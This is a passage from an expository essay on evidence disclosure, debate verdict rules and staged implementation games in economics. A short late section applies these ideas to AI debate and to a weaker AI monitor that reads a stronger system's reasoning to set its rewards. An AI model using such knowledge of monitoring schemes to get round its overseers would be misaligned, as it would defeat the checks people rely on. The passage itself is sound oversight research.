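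A listener who has to use one round can sometimes get part of this benefit from arbitrary categories. Sher gives an example that Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein devised. Five experts each support or oppose a request, with all 32 patterns equally likely. The listener wants to accept if at least three support it, but the speaker can present only two opinions. If any two supporting opinions were enough, the listener would wrongly accept in the ten patterns with exactly two supporters. The best one-round rule divides the experts into a group of two and a group of three, perhaps by a trait irrelevant to the request, such as gender, and requires two supporting opinions from the same group. Any three supporters include such a pair, so the listener still accepts whenever it should, and it wrongly accepts in only four patterns instead of ten.

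Choosing questions at random reduces the error further. The speaker names three supporters, and the listener asks for the opinions of two of them, chosen at random. A speaker with only two supporters passes this check one time in three, so the ten dangerous patterns cause as much error as 3⅓ certain mistakes.

### When is one question obviously the right one?

Sher's *foresight* condition guarantees that the best one-shot rule is as good as the best staged rule. It requires that in every state where the listener wants to accept, the speaker has an item of evidence that is hardest to misuse. Anyone who has that item in a state that calls for rejection must also have every other item available in the state they are imitating. The listener then gains nothing by asking for a different item, and the speaker can foresee which item the listener will ask for.

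The licence example doesn't satisfy foresight, because some unqualified applicants hold A without B and others hold B without A. But suppose the planner is also willing to approve applicants who hold only B. Then nobody it wants to reject holds B, so it can ask for B. Normality still fails, because an applicant with both documents can't show both, but foresight holds and one round is enough.

Bull and Watson use the same pattern of evidence to show that a document may have no fixed meaning, because the best evidence to show depends on the planner's goal. If the planner wants to approve applicants who hold both documents or only B, an applicant with both should show B. If the planner instead wants to approve those who hold both or only A, the same applicant should show A.

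Foresight is a weaker condition than normality because it only concerns evidence that separates states to accept from states to reject. It also guarantees less, since it ensures that one round can match the listener's best staged rule, but not necessarily every staged rule. One round can sometimes match the best staged rule even when foresight fails, as the licence example without a fine shows.

When foresight holds, the listener's problem becomes a standard network-flow problem. Each state the listener should accept is linked to every state it should reject where the speaker could imitate the speaker in the first state. The flow through a state can't exceed that state's probability. The largest possible flow equals the smallest possible error, because the listener must make a mistake in at least one of any two linked states.

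Conversation also makes the best rule easier to calculate. Sher proves that finding the best one-shot rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A computer can find the best staged rule efficiently by solving the linear program.

### When should a planner ask again?

The facts in these examples stay fixed. When facts change over time, the planner must also decide when to ask for evidence. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, motivate this problem with liver transplants in the United States, where a patient's priority depends on a score that combines laboratory results. Transplant centres must update the score every seven days for the sickest patients, but only once a year for the least sick. They may also report new results in between. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez cite administrative records showing that centres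 promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority, but wait until the end of the permitted period to report changes that lower it.

The model has two periods. A patient's need is either high or low in each period and is more likely to stay the same than to change. At the end of the second period, the planner decides whether to give the patient priority, and wants to do so only if the need is high at that time. The centre always wants priority for its patient. A test reveals the current need but is a burden on both sides. Even without a test, the centre may learn the need by chance, for example after a medical emergency. The centre can hide a result but cannot fake one.

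If the centre could be trusted, the planner would never request a test in the first period, because the result might be out of date by the time of the decision. When tests are neither very cheap nor very expensive, the planner would request one in the second period only if it had received no earlier result. The request would not depend on whether an earlier result was high or low.

The centre can exploit this policy when its own testing costs are low enough. It tests the patient early, without being asked, and reports the result only if it shows high need. The planner then expects high need and stops requesting tests, so the patient gets priority even if their need has since fallen.

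The planner does best to request a second test if the centre reports high need or reports nothing, but not if it reports low need. It gives priority only if the second period's result shows high need, and refuses it if the centre fails to produce a requested test. Because an early favourable result no longer secures priority, the centre loses its reason to test early and hide bad news. In exchange, the planner pays for some tests that it would have skipped with a trustworthy centre.

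The best policy changes when tests cost the planner more and the centre has less to gain from early testing. The planner then requests a second test unless it already has a result showing high or low need, and it grants priority after an early report of high need even if a later result contradicts that report. This distorts the decision itself but saves the cost of more tests.

In Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's model, the planner does not randomize its requests. Asking in steps helps because the facts change and tests are costly, so asking for everything at the start would be wasteful. The planner should check reports of high need more often than reports of low need, because the transplant centre has no reason to report low need falsely. The actual transplant schedule similarly requires the most frequent updates for patients with the highest priority.

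### What if the planner cannot commit?

In all these results, a planner announces rules and keeps to them. Sher shows that the listener in his model doesn't need to commit to rules in advance. Even if the listener decides what to do at each step, some equilibrium produces the same outcome as the best staged rule.

In the three-digit example, suppose a speaker with an even number of 1s tells the truth, while one with an odd number picks one digit at random and lies about it. If the listener asks for a digit and it matches the claim, the claim is true with probability ⅗, so the listener prefers to accept. If the digit doesn't match, the claim is certainly false and the listener prefers to reject. All three digits are equally informative, so the listener is also willing to choose among them at random.

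In the licence example, by contrast, the planner learns nothing by imposing the fine, because the applicant's failure to produce the document has already shown that the claim was false. For the fine to deter false claims, the applicant must believe that the planner would impose it anyway.

Sher's result also describes only the equilibrium that is best for the listener. Without commitment, the informed side may gain from a long conversation instead. *Long persuasion games* (Koessler and Forges, 2008) studies an expert who can certify private information to a decision-maker over several stages. In its leading example, whatever the expert's private information is, the expert can do better by delaying certification than in any equilibrium of the game where only the expert communicates.

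An informed party may also reveal evidence gradually to make sure of being paid. A seller who proves everything at once has nothing left to sell, and a buyer who has made no binding promise can then refuse to pay. If the seller instead reveals the proof in parts and waits for payment before each one, the seller gives up only the parts already shown if the buyer refuses.

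## What does a judge gain when two opponents answer each other in turn?

A listener who questions a single speaker picks questions at random because they don't know which part of the story is false. An informed opponent knows which part is false and has a reason to point it out. The judge may also gain from letting the two sides take turns, depending on what evidence they can show, how much of it the judge has time to examine, and how the judge decides who has won.

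### Five reports and time for two

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies this question in a small model that fits one of the paper's examples, an argument about two television channels. An expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, and each recommends the better channel for that day. Anna argues for channel A and Ben for channel B, before a judge who wants to choose the channel that most of the reports recommend. Both debaters have read all five reports, but the judge has time to read only two, and each debater can show only reports that favour their own side. The days stand for five equally important aspects of a case, none of which reveals anything about the others.

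The recommendations can follow 32 patterns. Glazer and Rubinstein count a pattern as one mistake if the judge picks the wrong channel, and as half a mistake if the judge picks the wrong channel half the time.

| Who shows what | Fewest possible mistakes |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two reports | 4 |
| Both debaters show one report at the same time | 5 |
| One debater shows a report, then the other answers with one | 3 |

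If only Anna speaks, the best rule is the one from Sher's example with five experts, which requires two favourable reports from the same group.

When both debaters show a report at once, one of the best rules arranges the days in a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and Ben wins if his day is next to Anna's. Suppose the reports favour Anna on Monday and Tuesday and Ben on the other three days, so that Ben should win. He can beat Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, but he has to guess which day Anna will show, and he loses half the time. Guessing makes Ben lose half the time in five patterns where he should win, and it does the same to Anna in five others, which adds up to five mistakes.

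If Ben could hear Anna's report first, he wouldn't have to guess. But under the same rule he would then win all ten of those patterns, including the five that Anna should win, so the judge would still make five mistakes. To gain anything from the change of order, the judge also has to change the rule for picking the winner. This rule makes only three mistakes:

| Anna shows the report for | Ben wins only if he answers with |
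|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose the reports favour Anna on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. If she opens with Wednesday, Ben answers with Thursday and wins. If she opens with Friday, he wins with either of his two reports. But if she opens with Tuesday, he needs Wednesday or Friday, and both favour her. So she opens with Tuesday and wins, as she should. She has shown only one report, but the judge can infer from Ben's failure to answer it that Wednesday and Friday also favour her.

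The judge still decides wrongly in three cases. Anna wins when only Monday and Tuesday favour her, or only Wednesday and Thursday, and she loses when only Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour her.

No sequential rule can make fewer than three mistakes. To win with a given opening, Anna needs that report and every report that would answer it. She has only five possible openings, but there are ten patterns in which exactly three reports favour her. If every opening had two answers, each would win her one of those patterns, and she would wrongly lose the other five. An opening with a single answer, such as Monday, wins her three of the ten, but it also lets her win wrongly when she holds only the two reports involved. Two openings of this kind and three with two answers can win her nine of the ten patterns, which leaves one wrong loss and two wrong wins. A third opening with a single answer would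 bring the wrong wins alone to three. An opening that Ben could never answer would cause five mistakes on its own.

### Why some answers are stronger than others

In the table, Wednesday's report answers Tuesday's but Thursday's doesn't, although the two reports are equally reliable. If any report of Ben's could answer any report of Anna's, Anna would win only if all five reports favoured her. If no answer counted, she would win with a single favourable report. The judge would be wrong in 15 patterns in either case.

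A judge learns more from an answer when only certain answers win. Ben would give a winning answer if he had one, so any other answer implies that he doesn't. In an earlier draft of the paper, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) work out what a judge should believe. If Anna opens with Monday and Ben answers with Wednesday, the judge has seen one report for each side, but the probability that Anna is right is ¾, because Ben would have answered with Tuesday if it had supported him. If he does answer with Tuesday, the probability is only ⅕.

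These beliefs also mean that the judge doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because a judge who decides freely after hearing both reports can follow the same table in equilibrium. But the game also has worse equilibria. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, Anna shows the first report of the week that favours her, Ben shows the next one that favours him, and the judge makes seven mistakes.

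The best rules also violate the seemingly sensible principle that if one argument beats another, it should do so whichever comes first. Anna wins if she opens with Monday and Ben answers with Wednesday, and she also wins if they swap days. Every optimal rule has pairs like this, because the principle requires one winning answer for each of the ten pairs of days, and an optimal rule allows at most eight.

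People seem to have similar intuitions about what makes a good answer. Glazer and Rubinstein told 58 students at Tel Aviv University that an opponent had cited Tuesday's report, and asked whether they would reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday's. Another question described a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. When the opponent cited Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels as the best reply over Manila, Cairo and Mexico City. When the opponent cited Bangkok, half of 38 students chose Manila. The samples are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein ask for more experiments. They suggest that preferring a "close" counterargument need not be a fallacy, since a good debate rule can also give equally informative arguments different force.

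But the best rule is hard to put into words. In the draft's example, a judge can describe the five capitals only as inside or outside the Far East. This judge's best sequential rule requires the second debater to answer with a city from the same group as the opening city, and it leads to seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group leads to only four. A judge who needs a simple rule may therefore do better without the second debater.

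### Claims that an opponent can refute

So far, the debaters could only show reports. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the judge can avoid all mistakes if Anna may also make a claim. She names three days that she says favour her, and Ben wins only if he shows that the report for one of those days favours him. If Anna has a majority, she can name three days truthfully and Ben has no reply. If she doesn't, any three days she names include at least one that favours Ben. The judge sees at most one report. Ben can always expose Anna's lie because he knows which claim is false, whereas a single speaker's lie could survive the listener's random questions.

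Lipman and Seppi (1995) had already studied this advantage more generally in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of inference rules that lead a judge to the whole truth even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers have conflicting preferences, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little. Glazer and Rubinstein describe the resulting equilibrium as one in which the judge believes a certain party unless the other refutes its claim. Lipman's *Language and Economics* (2002) presents a version in which both debaters know the state, and the judge's best action depends on the state but the debaters' preferences do not.

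A variant of the personal injury trial shows why so little proof is enough. The plaintiff lists the belongings she says the accident destroyed. The defendant has a photograph of each item that survived, but has time to show only one. The judge awards the full value of the list unless the photograph refutes part of it, in which case the judge awards the lowest amount consistent with the evidence.

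If the plaintiff lists an item that survived, the defendant shows its photograph to reduce the award. The true damage is always consistent with that photograph, so the lowest award consistent with it can't be more than an honest plaintiff would have received. The plaintiff therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. No photograph can refute an honest list, so the plaintiff can safely tell the truth.

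This works because of a *refutability* condition: for every false claim that would benefit the plaintiff, the defendant has an item of evidence that refutes it. The defendant need not be able to prove the true damage or refute a claim that is too low. The condition is still stricter than measurability in one respect, because measurability would hold even if only the plaintiff had the photographs. In return, the judge doesn't have to pay anyone to show evidence, since the defendant already benefits from a lower award.

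Taking turns matters because the defendant can show only one photograph, and which one refutes the plaintiff depends on what the plaintiff lies about. Who makes the claim also matters. If the defendant began by listing the items that survived, the plaintiff would need proof that some of them had not, and the photographs would not help. The judge should therefore ask for the claim from the side whose lies the other side can refute.

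### When a reply makes the first speaker hold back

Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about taking turns. They study *Bayesian persuasion*, in which experts influence a judge by choosing what to investigate. The experts start out knowing no more than the judge. Each one designs an experiment, which can be anything from useless to conclusive, and cannot hide the result. The judge sees all the results and then takes the action that looks best. Li and Norman give the example of the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which economists for the two sides analysed the same data with different statistical models and rebutted each other's reports.

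Li and Norman find that, for almost all preferences, the equilibrium in which experts take turns is never more informative than one in which they act at the same time without randomising. Each may reveal something the other doesn't, in which case neither is more informative. But if there are only two possible states, acting at the same time always reveals at least as much.

In one of their examples, adding a second expert makes the judge become certain half as often. The judge initially thinks a hypothesis is true with probability ¾. Alone, the first expert would choose an experiment that moves this probability to ½ or 1 with equal chances. But if it fell to ½, a second expert would run another experiment that moved it to 0 or ⅔, which would be bad for the first. The first expert therefore chooses a weaker experiment, which moves the probability to ⅔ three times out of four and to 1 the rest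 of the time. The second expert is satisfied with ⅔ and adds nothing.

If both experts had to act at the same time, the first could not use a weak experiment to prevent a reply. The judge's belief could not settle at ⅔, because the first expert would want to investigate further, and it could not settle at ½, because the second expert would want to. If neither expert randomises, the judge learns the truth.

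Longer exchanges don't help much either. Li and Norman show that giving an expert extra turns before their last one doesn't change which beliefs can last to the end of the game, since the expert could reveal the same things later. The only exception is an extra turn at the very start, which can matter because the first expert to act chooses among those beliefs.

Their comparison can fail if experts who act at the same time randomise, or if their experiments must be independent of each other, and taking turns can then be more informative. The problem of holding back largely disappears between strict opponents. Li and Norman prove that the judge learns everything, in any order of play, if at every uncertain belief that matters for the decision at least one expert prefers full disclosure. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, full disclosure can't make both worse off, so one of them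 prefers it unless both are indifferent.

The models give different results because their speakers can do different things. Li and Norman's experts can create evidence of any precision, whereas Anna can show only reports that already exist. The experts can also present as much as they like in one turn, so a later turn doesn't let them present more. Anna and Ben can show only one report each, so Ben gains a lot from knowing which one to answer.

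The third difference is that Li and Norman's judge has no specially designed verdict rule and just responds to the results. This matters less than it seems, because Glazer and Rubinstein's judge can also use the best rule in equilibrium without committing to it. It matters more that Anna and Ben know things the judge doesn't, because this lets the judge learn from a weak answer. An expert who knows no more than the judge reveals no private information by choosing a weak experiment. Li and Norman conclude that strategy alone cannot justify repeated rebuttals, and that the explanation has to involve private information or limits on what a single argument can convey.

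### How much can a verdict rule do in a larger debate?

Glazer and Rubinstein could find the best rule by hand because their case has only five aspects. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* asks how well a judge can do in larger cases if the judge can commit to any rule. The two debaters make one submission each, simultaneously, and each wants only to win. The true state determines which submissions each debater can make. The rule sets each debater's probability of winning for every possible pair of submissions.

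In the main example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone together with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite views must each submit four supporting cases from history. Of 40 known increases, 32 support one economist and eight support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. Both can find four, so counting the submitted cases doesn't help. But the economist with 32 cases can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, while the other can do so in only 70. The politician can use this difference by adding an irrelevant requirement, such as a preference for countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more choices is more likely to meet it.

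Under a more effective rule, the politician marks about 0.45% of all possible submissions at random and announces them. A marked submission beats an unmarked one, and the politician tosses a coin in advance to settle each possible contest between two marked ones. On average, the economist with the stronger case has about 162 marked submissions available, and the other has fewer than one. That economist can therefore almost always find a submission that beats anything the other could send. A rule of this kind picks the wrong economist at most 0.0035% of the time.

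This rule works only if the economists know each other's options. If each knows only their own, the politician can rank all possible submissions at random and choose the economist who sends the higher-ranked one. The weaker side then wins about 0.2% of the time (70 in 36,030). In some cases where the debaters don't know each other's options, the error shrinks at best in proportion to the weaker side's share of the options, whatever rule is used.

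Extra options can even make the right side less likely to win. Suppose each debater holds one item from rock, paper and scissors, and the debater who should win always holds the item that beats the other's. The usual rules of the game then give the right verdict every time. But if that debater holds all three items, they can no longer work out which one the opponent has, and any rule gives the wrong verdict at least a sixth of the time.

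All these low error rates depend on the right side having many more possible submissions than the wrong side. The rules measure how much choice a debater has, so they work poorly when a single document settles the question. Good rules can also be hard to find. *Designing Rules* proves that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-hard, as is finding the best one-shot rule in Sher's model. Calculating the error of a given rule is easier, but in the minimum wage example a full table of verdicts would have about 65 million rows and as many columns.

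The model can represent a turn-by-turn debate by treating a debater's complete plan of replies as a single submission. But a real judge hears only the reply the debater actually gives. If Anna opens with Monday and Ben answers with Tuesday, the judge can't tell whether Ben would have answered every opening with Tuesday, so the verdict can't depend on whether he would have. A real judge therefore can't enforce many of the rules that the model allows, and it is an open question whether similar error bounds hold without them.

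## How can a staged game make the right outcome the only equilibrium?

When Glazer and Rubinstein's judge decides freely after a debate, the best equilibrium exists alongside worse ones. Full implementation requires a game with no bad equilibria. One-shot mechanisms remove them by rewarding an agent who deviates when the others lie. A staged game can also rely on what agents expect to happen later. When one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, the first cuts evenly because the second would take the larger piece.

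Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed how much such expectations can achieve even when agents have no evidence.

### A claim, a challenge and a test

Moore and Repullo discuss a bridge that several households want and have to pay for. In a version with two people, the bridge costs $150. It is worth $100 to Dan, and either $100 or $1,000 to Carol. Dan and Carol both know which, but the council building the bridge doesn't. The council wants to build it in either case, and wants Carol to pay more if she values it more. It wants to charge them $75 each if the bridge is worth $100 to her, and to charge Carol $120 and Dan $30 if it is worth $1,000 to her.

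No one-shot mechanism can fully implement this rule in Nash equilibrium, because the rule fails Maskin monotonicity. When the bridge becomes more valuable to Carol, building it for $75 each can only move up in her ranking, and Dan's ranking stays the same. Monotonicity would therefore require the council to keep charging $75 each, but the rule changes the charges.

The three-stage game that Moore and Repullo present for two people trading goods solves this problem too:

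1. Carol says what the bridge is worth to her. If she says $1,000, the council builds it, and she pays $120 and Dan $30.
2. If she says $100, Dan can accept or challenge her claim. If he accepts, the council builds the bridge and they pay $75 each.
3. If Dan challenges, Carol chooses between having no bridge and paying the full $150 for it herself.

The table shows what each outcome is worth to them after they have paid:

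| Outcome | Carol, if she values it at $100 | Carol, if she values it at $1,000 | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays $75 | $25 | $925 | $25 |
| Carol pays $120, Dan $30 | −$20 | $880 | $70 |
| No bridge | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Carol pays $150 | −$50 | $850 | $100 |

Suppose the bridge is worth $1,000 to Carol but she says $100. If Dan challenges her, she will pay the full cost rather than lose the bridge, and Dan will get it for nothing. He therefore challenges. Carol expects this, so she tells the truth and gets $880 instead of $850. If the bridge really is worth only $100 to her, she would give it up if challenged and Dan would lose his $25, so he accepts her honest claim.

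This game also has a bad Nash equilibrium. Carol, who values the bridge at $1,000, says $100 and plans to give up the bridge if Dan challenges her. Dan accepts because of this threat, and neither of them gains by changing strategy alone. But carrying out the threat would cost Carol $850, so subgame perfection rules out both the threat and the bad equilibrium.

Staged games can implement many more social choice functions because the test may use outcomes that the planner never wants. Maskin monotonicity requires some outcome to rise above the wanted outcome itself in somebody's ranking. Moore and Repullo's key condition, as Ben-Porath and Lipman restate it, is that whenever the planner wants different outcomes in two states, some agent ranks some pair of outcomes in opposite orders in the two states. Carol's ranking of "no bridge" and "Carol pays $150" reverses, although the council wants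 neither outcome.

What Moore and Repullo call "economic environments" have at least one divisible private good, such as money, that agents want more of. They show that in such an environment with three or more agents, a staged game can fully implement any function from the agents' preferences to outcomes. Two agents can be enough if the planner can throw away enough of the good. These games need at most three stages, but the general versions are much more complicated than the bridge game, and agents sometimes have to move at the same time.

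Contracts are one use for such games. Two firms may both know the costs and demand that should determine the price of their trade, but a court can't observe either, so it can't enforce a price that depends on them. The firms can instead sign a contract that commits them to play a game whose moves the court can observe.

### Replacing the test with evidence

Moore and Repullo's test doesn't work in the personal injury trial, because the plaintiff prefers a higher award whatever the damage was. Ben-Porath and Lipman therefore replace the choice at the third stage with a request for evidence. The plaintiff's response to a challenge then depends on what the plaintiff can prove, which depends on the truth.

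Suppose the damage was 1, 2 or 3, in thousands of dollars. The plaintiff can prove that it was at least any amount up to the true one, but can't prove that it was no higher. The defendant also knows the damage but can't prove anything. Applied to this case, Ben-Porath and Lipman's game has three moves:

1. The plaintiff claims an amount.
2. The defendant accepts, and the court awards that amount, or challenges by naming a different amount.
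3. After a challenge, the plaintiff shows one item of evidence. The court still awards the amount the plaintiff claimed, but it also orders the payments below.

| Defendant's challenge | Plaintiff's evidence | Plaintiff | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a lower amount | refutes the defendant's amount | pays 3 | pays 3 |
| Names a lower amount | doesn't refute it | pays 3.1 | receives 3 |
| Names a higher amount | refutes the plaintiff's own claim | pays 3 | receives 3 |
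| Names a higher amount | doesn't refute it | pays 3.1 | pays 3 |

The main payment is 3 because it must exceed the value of any change in the award, which is at most 2. The extra 0.1 gives the plaintiff a reason to show the evidence.

Suppose the damage was 2. We solve the game backwards, starting with the plaintiff's evidence. It can no longer affect the award, and showing the right item saves the plaintiff 0.1, so the plaintiff shows it whenever possible.

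The defendant can predict this. If the plaintiff has claimed 3, the defendant names 2 and receives 3, because the plaintiff can't prove the damage was more than 2. Naming 1 would be a mistake, since the plaintiff can refute that. If the plaintiff has claimed only 1, the defendant again names 2. The plaintiff then proves the damage was at least 2, which refutes the plaintiff's own claim but saves 0.1.

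If the plaintiff has honestly claimed 2, the defendant cannot gain by challenging. If the defendant names 1, the plaintiff can refute it, and if the defendant names 3, the plaintiff has no evidence against the honest claim. The defendant would pay 3 in either case, so accepting the claim is better.

The plaintiff therefore faces these results:

| Plaintiff claims | Defendant's best reply | Plaintiff's total | Defendant's total |
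|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | names 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| 2 | accepts | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | names 2 | 3 − 3.1 = −0.1 | −3 + 3 = 0 |

The plaintiff claims 2, the defendant accepts, and nobody pays a fine. The same reasoning leads to an honest claim when the damage is 1 or 3.

This trial illustrates the method, but the court doesn't need three moves here. It could award whatever amount the plaintiff proves, and the plaintiff would always show the strongest proof available.

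That simple rule fails when evidence hurts the person who holds it. Suppose the plaintiff's only evidence is photographs of belongings that survived, which prove that the damage was *at most* some amount. The plaintiff would rather not show them. In the staged game, with the payments for lower and higher amounts swapped, if a plaintiff who suffered damage of 1 claims 3, the defendant names 1. The award can no longer change, so the plaintiff shows the photographs to save 0.1, and the defendant receives 3. The plaintiff ends up with 0 instead of the 1 from an honest claim.

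In the earlier version of the trial, the defendant held the photographs and could refute the plaintiff immediately. In this version, the plaintiff holds them and has to speak twice, first to make the claim and then to show the evidence. Lipman and Seppi mostly studied sequences in which each party speaks only once, and Ben-Porath and Lipman note that their own results cannot be achieved with such sequences.

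The plaintiff could still threaten to withhold the photographs, which would make the defendant pay 3 for a justified challenge. Carrying out this threat would cost the plaintiff only 0.1, whereas Carol's would have cost her $850. Subgame perfection rules out both threats, but a real defendant might take the plaintiff's more seriously. The court could make it more expensive to carry out by raising the extra fine.

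### From one trial to any measurable rule

Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that a game of this kind can fully implement every measurable social choice function if there are at least two agents, all of them know the state, and the planner can impose large enough fines. They also assume *boundedness*, a limit on how much money any change of decision is worth to any agent. Without it, no fine would be certain to deter every lie. The game has *perfect information*, meaning agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves.

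In the general game, each agent in turn makes a claim about the state, and the next agent can accept or challenge it. The first agent checks the last one's claim. A challenge ends the game, so no agent shows evidence more than once, and most never show any.

These challenges give each agent a reason to claim a state in which they would have exactly the evidence they do have, though the claim may be wrong in other respects. If nobody challenges, the planner infers each agent's evidence from that agent's own claim. The planner then knows what evidence everyone has, and measurability ensures that only one decision fits it. In the trial, the defendant never has any evidence, so the court can skip the defendant's claim.

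When both the claimant and the challenger pay a fine, the money can't go to either of them without changing their incentives. If there is a third agent, the planner can give the money to that agent, so the payments add up to zero.

The planner doesn't have to know the agents' preferences, only an upper limit on how much a decision is worth to them. The agents don't have to know each other's preferences either, because the fines outweigh anything else they might want. But the agents do have to know the state, and even slight doubt about it can cause trouble in staged games.

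The theorem also assumes that the state determines what evidence each agent holds. Banerjee and Chen (2022) study agents whose evidence depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent has a document 80% of the time in one state and 50% of the time in another. In the first state, the agent can show the document five out of every eight times it is available, and so produce it 50% of the time, as in the second state. Banerjee and Chen define a "perfect deception" as a case where agents' reports reproduce the evidence pattern of a false state. No mechanism can detect a perfect deception, and in their setting full implementation is possible if and only if there are none.

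### What if agents can forge evidence?

The argument so far assumes that agents can hide evidence but not fake it. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that their results still hold if agents can forge any evidence at some cost, however small, as long as the planner sets the extra fine below that cost.

In the trial, suppose the damage was 2, the plaintiff has claimed 3, and the defendant has challenged by naming 2. Forging proof that the damage was at least 3 would cost the plaintiff 0.2. The forgery would make the defendant pay 3 instead of receiving 3, but it would save the plaintiff only 0.1, so the plaintiff doesn't forge. If the court awarded whatever the plaintiff proved, the same forgery would raise the award by 1, which is more than the forgery costs.

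The game makes forgery unattractive by separating the evidence from the award. But the extra fine now has to stay small, because a larger one would make forgery more tempting. With a small fine, a plaintiff loses little by withholding real evidence, so a threat to do so is more believable.

The timing of the cost also matters. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's model, an agent pays for a forgery only when presenting it. Suppose the plaintiff could instead buy the forged proof before making a claim, and the defendant knew about it. Once challenged, the plaintiff would show the proof, because doing so would save 0.1 at no further cost. The defendant would therefore accept the false claim of 3. The plaintiff would gain from forging in advance whenever the forgery cost less than the 1 it added to the award, so a tiny cost would no longer prevent it.

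### Dividing goods without fines

A planner who is dividing up goods may not need fines. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove this for problems with two or more agents who care only about their own share and always want more. At least one good must be divisible, and the planner's rule must give every agent at least some minimum amount of it in every state. If the rule is also measurable, a perfect-information game can implement it without payments.

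Suppose a ministry has a budget of 100 to divide between two departments, and always wants each to get at least 10. The game has the same moves as before, but after a challenge the ministry uses shares of the budget in place of fines:

| After a challenge | Challenged department gets | Challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge succeeds because the department shows evidence against its own claim | 5 | 95 |
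| Challenge succeeds because the department can't refute the challenger's version | 0 | 100 |
| Challenge fails because the department refutes the challenger's version | 5 | 0 |
| Challenge fails because the department shows nothing against its own claim | 0 | 0 |

A department caught in a lie gets at most 5, less than the 10 it could guarantee itself by telling the truth. A department that exposes a lie gets at least 95, more than the ministry would ever want to give it. A challenge to an honest claim earns nothing. A challenged department keeps 5 by showing the right evidence, so it shows that evidence if it can. The game therefore has the same solution as before.

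The ministry uses the budget instead of fines to punish departments, but the threatened punishments are still harsh. After an unjustified challenge, the ministry would have to leave an honest department with at most 5 and keep the rest of the money. However, Ben-Porath and Lipman show that for any number of agents, there are measurable functions that no staged game can implement without payments.

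### Staged games for AI systems

The sequence of claim, challenge and evidence resembles a debate between AI systems, but nobody seems to have published a theorem on full implementation in AI debate through gradual disclosure of evidence. Bergemann and colleagues model AI agents that can hide evidence but not fake it, but the paper leaves robust full implementation for future work.

Bergemann and colleagues give a staged construction with a unique solution for a related problem. A strong AI system knows the state and chooses an action, and a person wants the action to match the state. The system may be biased toward actions that are somewhat too high or too low. A weaker AI monitor doesn't know the state but can observe this bias, perhaps by reading the stronger system's reasoning. The person designs a set of reward schedules for the stronger system in advance and lets the monitor choose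 one. With the set that Bergemann and colleagues construct, the monitor's only best choice is a schedule that makes the right action the stronger system's only best choice. This works even though the person doesn't know the monitor's own bias. However, the monitor doesn't disclose any evidence, and the result depends on a simple model in which losses grow with the square of the error.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) also solves a game backwards, with several AI agents that answer a question in turn and see all earlier answers. With an even number of agents, the person chooses the correct answer whenever at least half of them give it. Suppose there are two agents, and each wants the person to choose its answer. If the first answers wrongly, the second can win alone by answering correctly, so the first does better to answer correctly too. This order of play helps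 only because a tie goes to the correct answer.

### What do the steps themselves add?

Staging the game matters less than a comparison of Ben-Porath and Lipman's two mechanisms suggests. Their staged game needs only two agents, rather than the three in their one-shot mechanism, and it removes the integer game. But Banerjee and colleagues achieve both improvements in a single round.

| | Ben-Porath and Lipman, one-shot | Banerjee and colleagues, one-shot | Ben-Porath and Lipman, staged |
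|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest agents | three | two | two |
| Integer game | yes | no | no |
| Payments | as small as the planner likes | large with two agents | large |
| Agents must be able to show all evidence at once | yes | yes | no |
| Equilibrium | Nash | Nash | subgame-perfect |

Protection against forgery isn't special to staged games either, since Ben-Porath and Lipman's one-shot mechanism also tolerates forgery at any positive cost.

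A one-shot game can also divide goods without payments in some cases. Kartik and Tercieux's conditions hold in the budget problem if at least three departments can each show all their evidence at once, because the ministry can always reward one department with part of another's share. But their proof uses an integer game, which the staged game avoids. The staged game also works with two departments, and when departments can't show all their evidence at once.

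The steps make a clearer difference when agents can't show all their evidence at once. In the earlier example, a licence applicant holds document A, document B or both, but can show only one. The planner wants to approve only applicants who hold both. Suppose there is also a rival who knows what the applicant holds but has no evidence.

If the agents don't choose their messages at random, the rival makes no difference in a one-shot game. An applicant with only one document can still copy a qualified applicant who shows that document, and the rival has no new way to respond. Adding more witnesses who have no evidence wouldn't help either.

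The staged game solves the problem by letting the rival speak before the applicant chooses a document. If an applicant with only A claims to hold both, the rival says "only A". The applicant cannot refute this without B, and so pays the fine. An applicant who holds both can show whichever document the rival says is missing, so the rival has no reason to challenge.

A planner who questions the applicant alone has to choose which document to request at random. Having an informed rival choose instead reduces the fine needed. With ten documents, random requests deter an applicant who holds nine only if the fine is more than nine times the value of approval. The rival always names the missing document, so the fine only has to exceed what the decision is worth to either the applicant or the rival.

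Steps also expand what a planner can achieve when agents have no evidence but their preferences differ between states, as in the bridge game.

Having agents move one at a time has drawbacks, however. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that even with three agents, small payments are not always enough in a perfect-information game, whereas they are enough in their one-shot mechanism. Gradual disclosure can also make it harder to get honest reports when agents have no evidence. Celik (2013) studies agents who reveal private information over time. Even when a rule already gives agents an incentive to be honest, Celik needs an additional monotonicity condition to guarantee that the rule can be implemented with any order of revelation.

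## How much of the work do punishments do?

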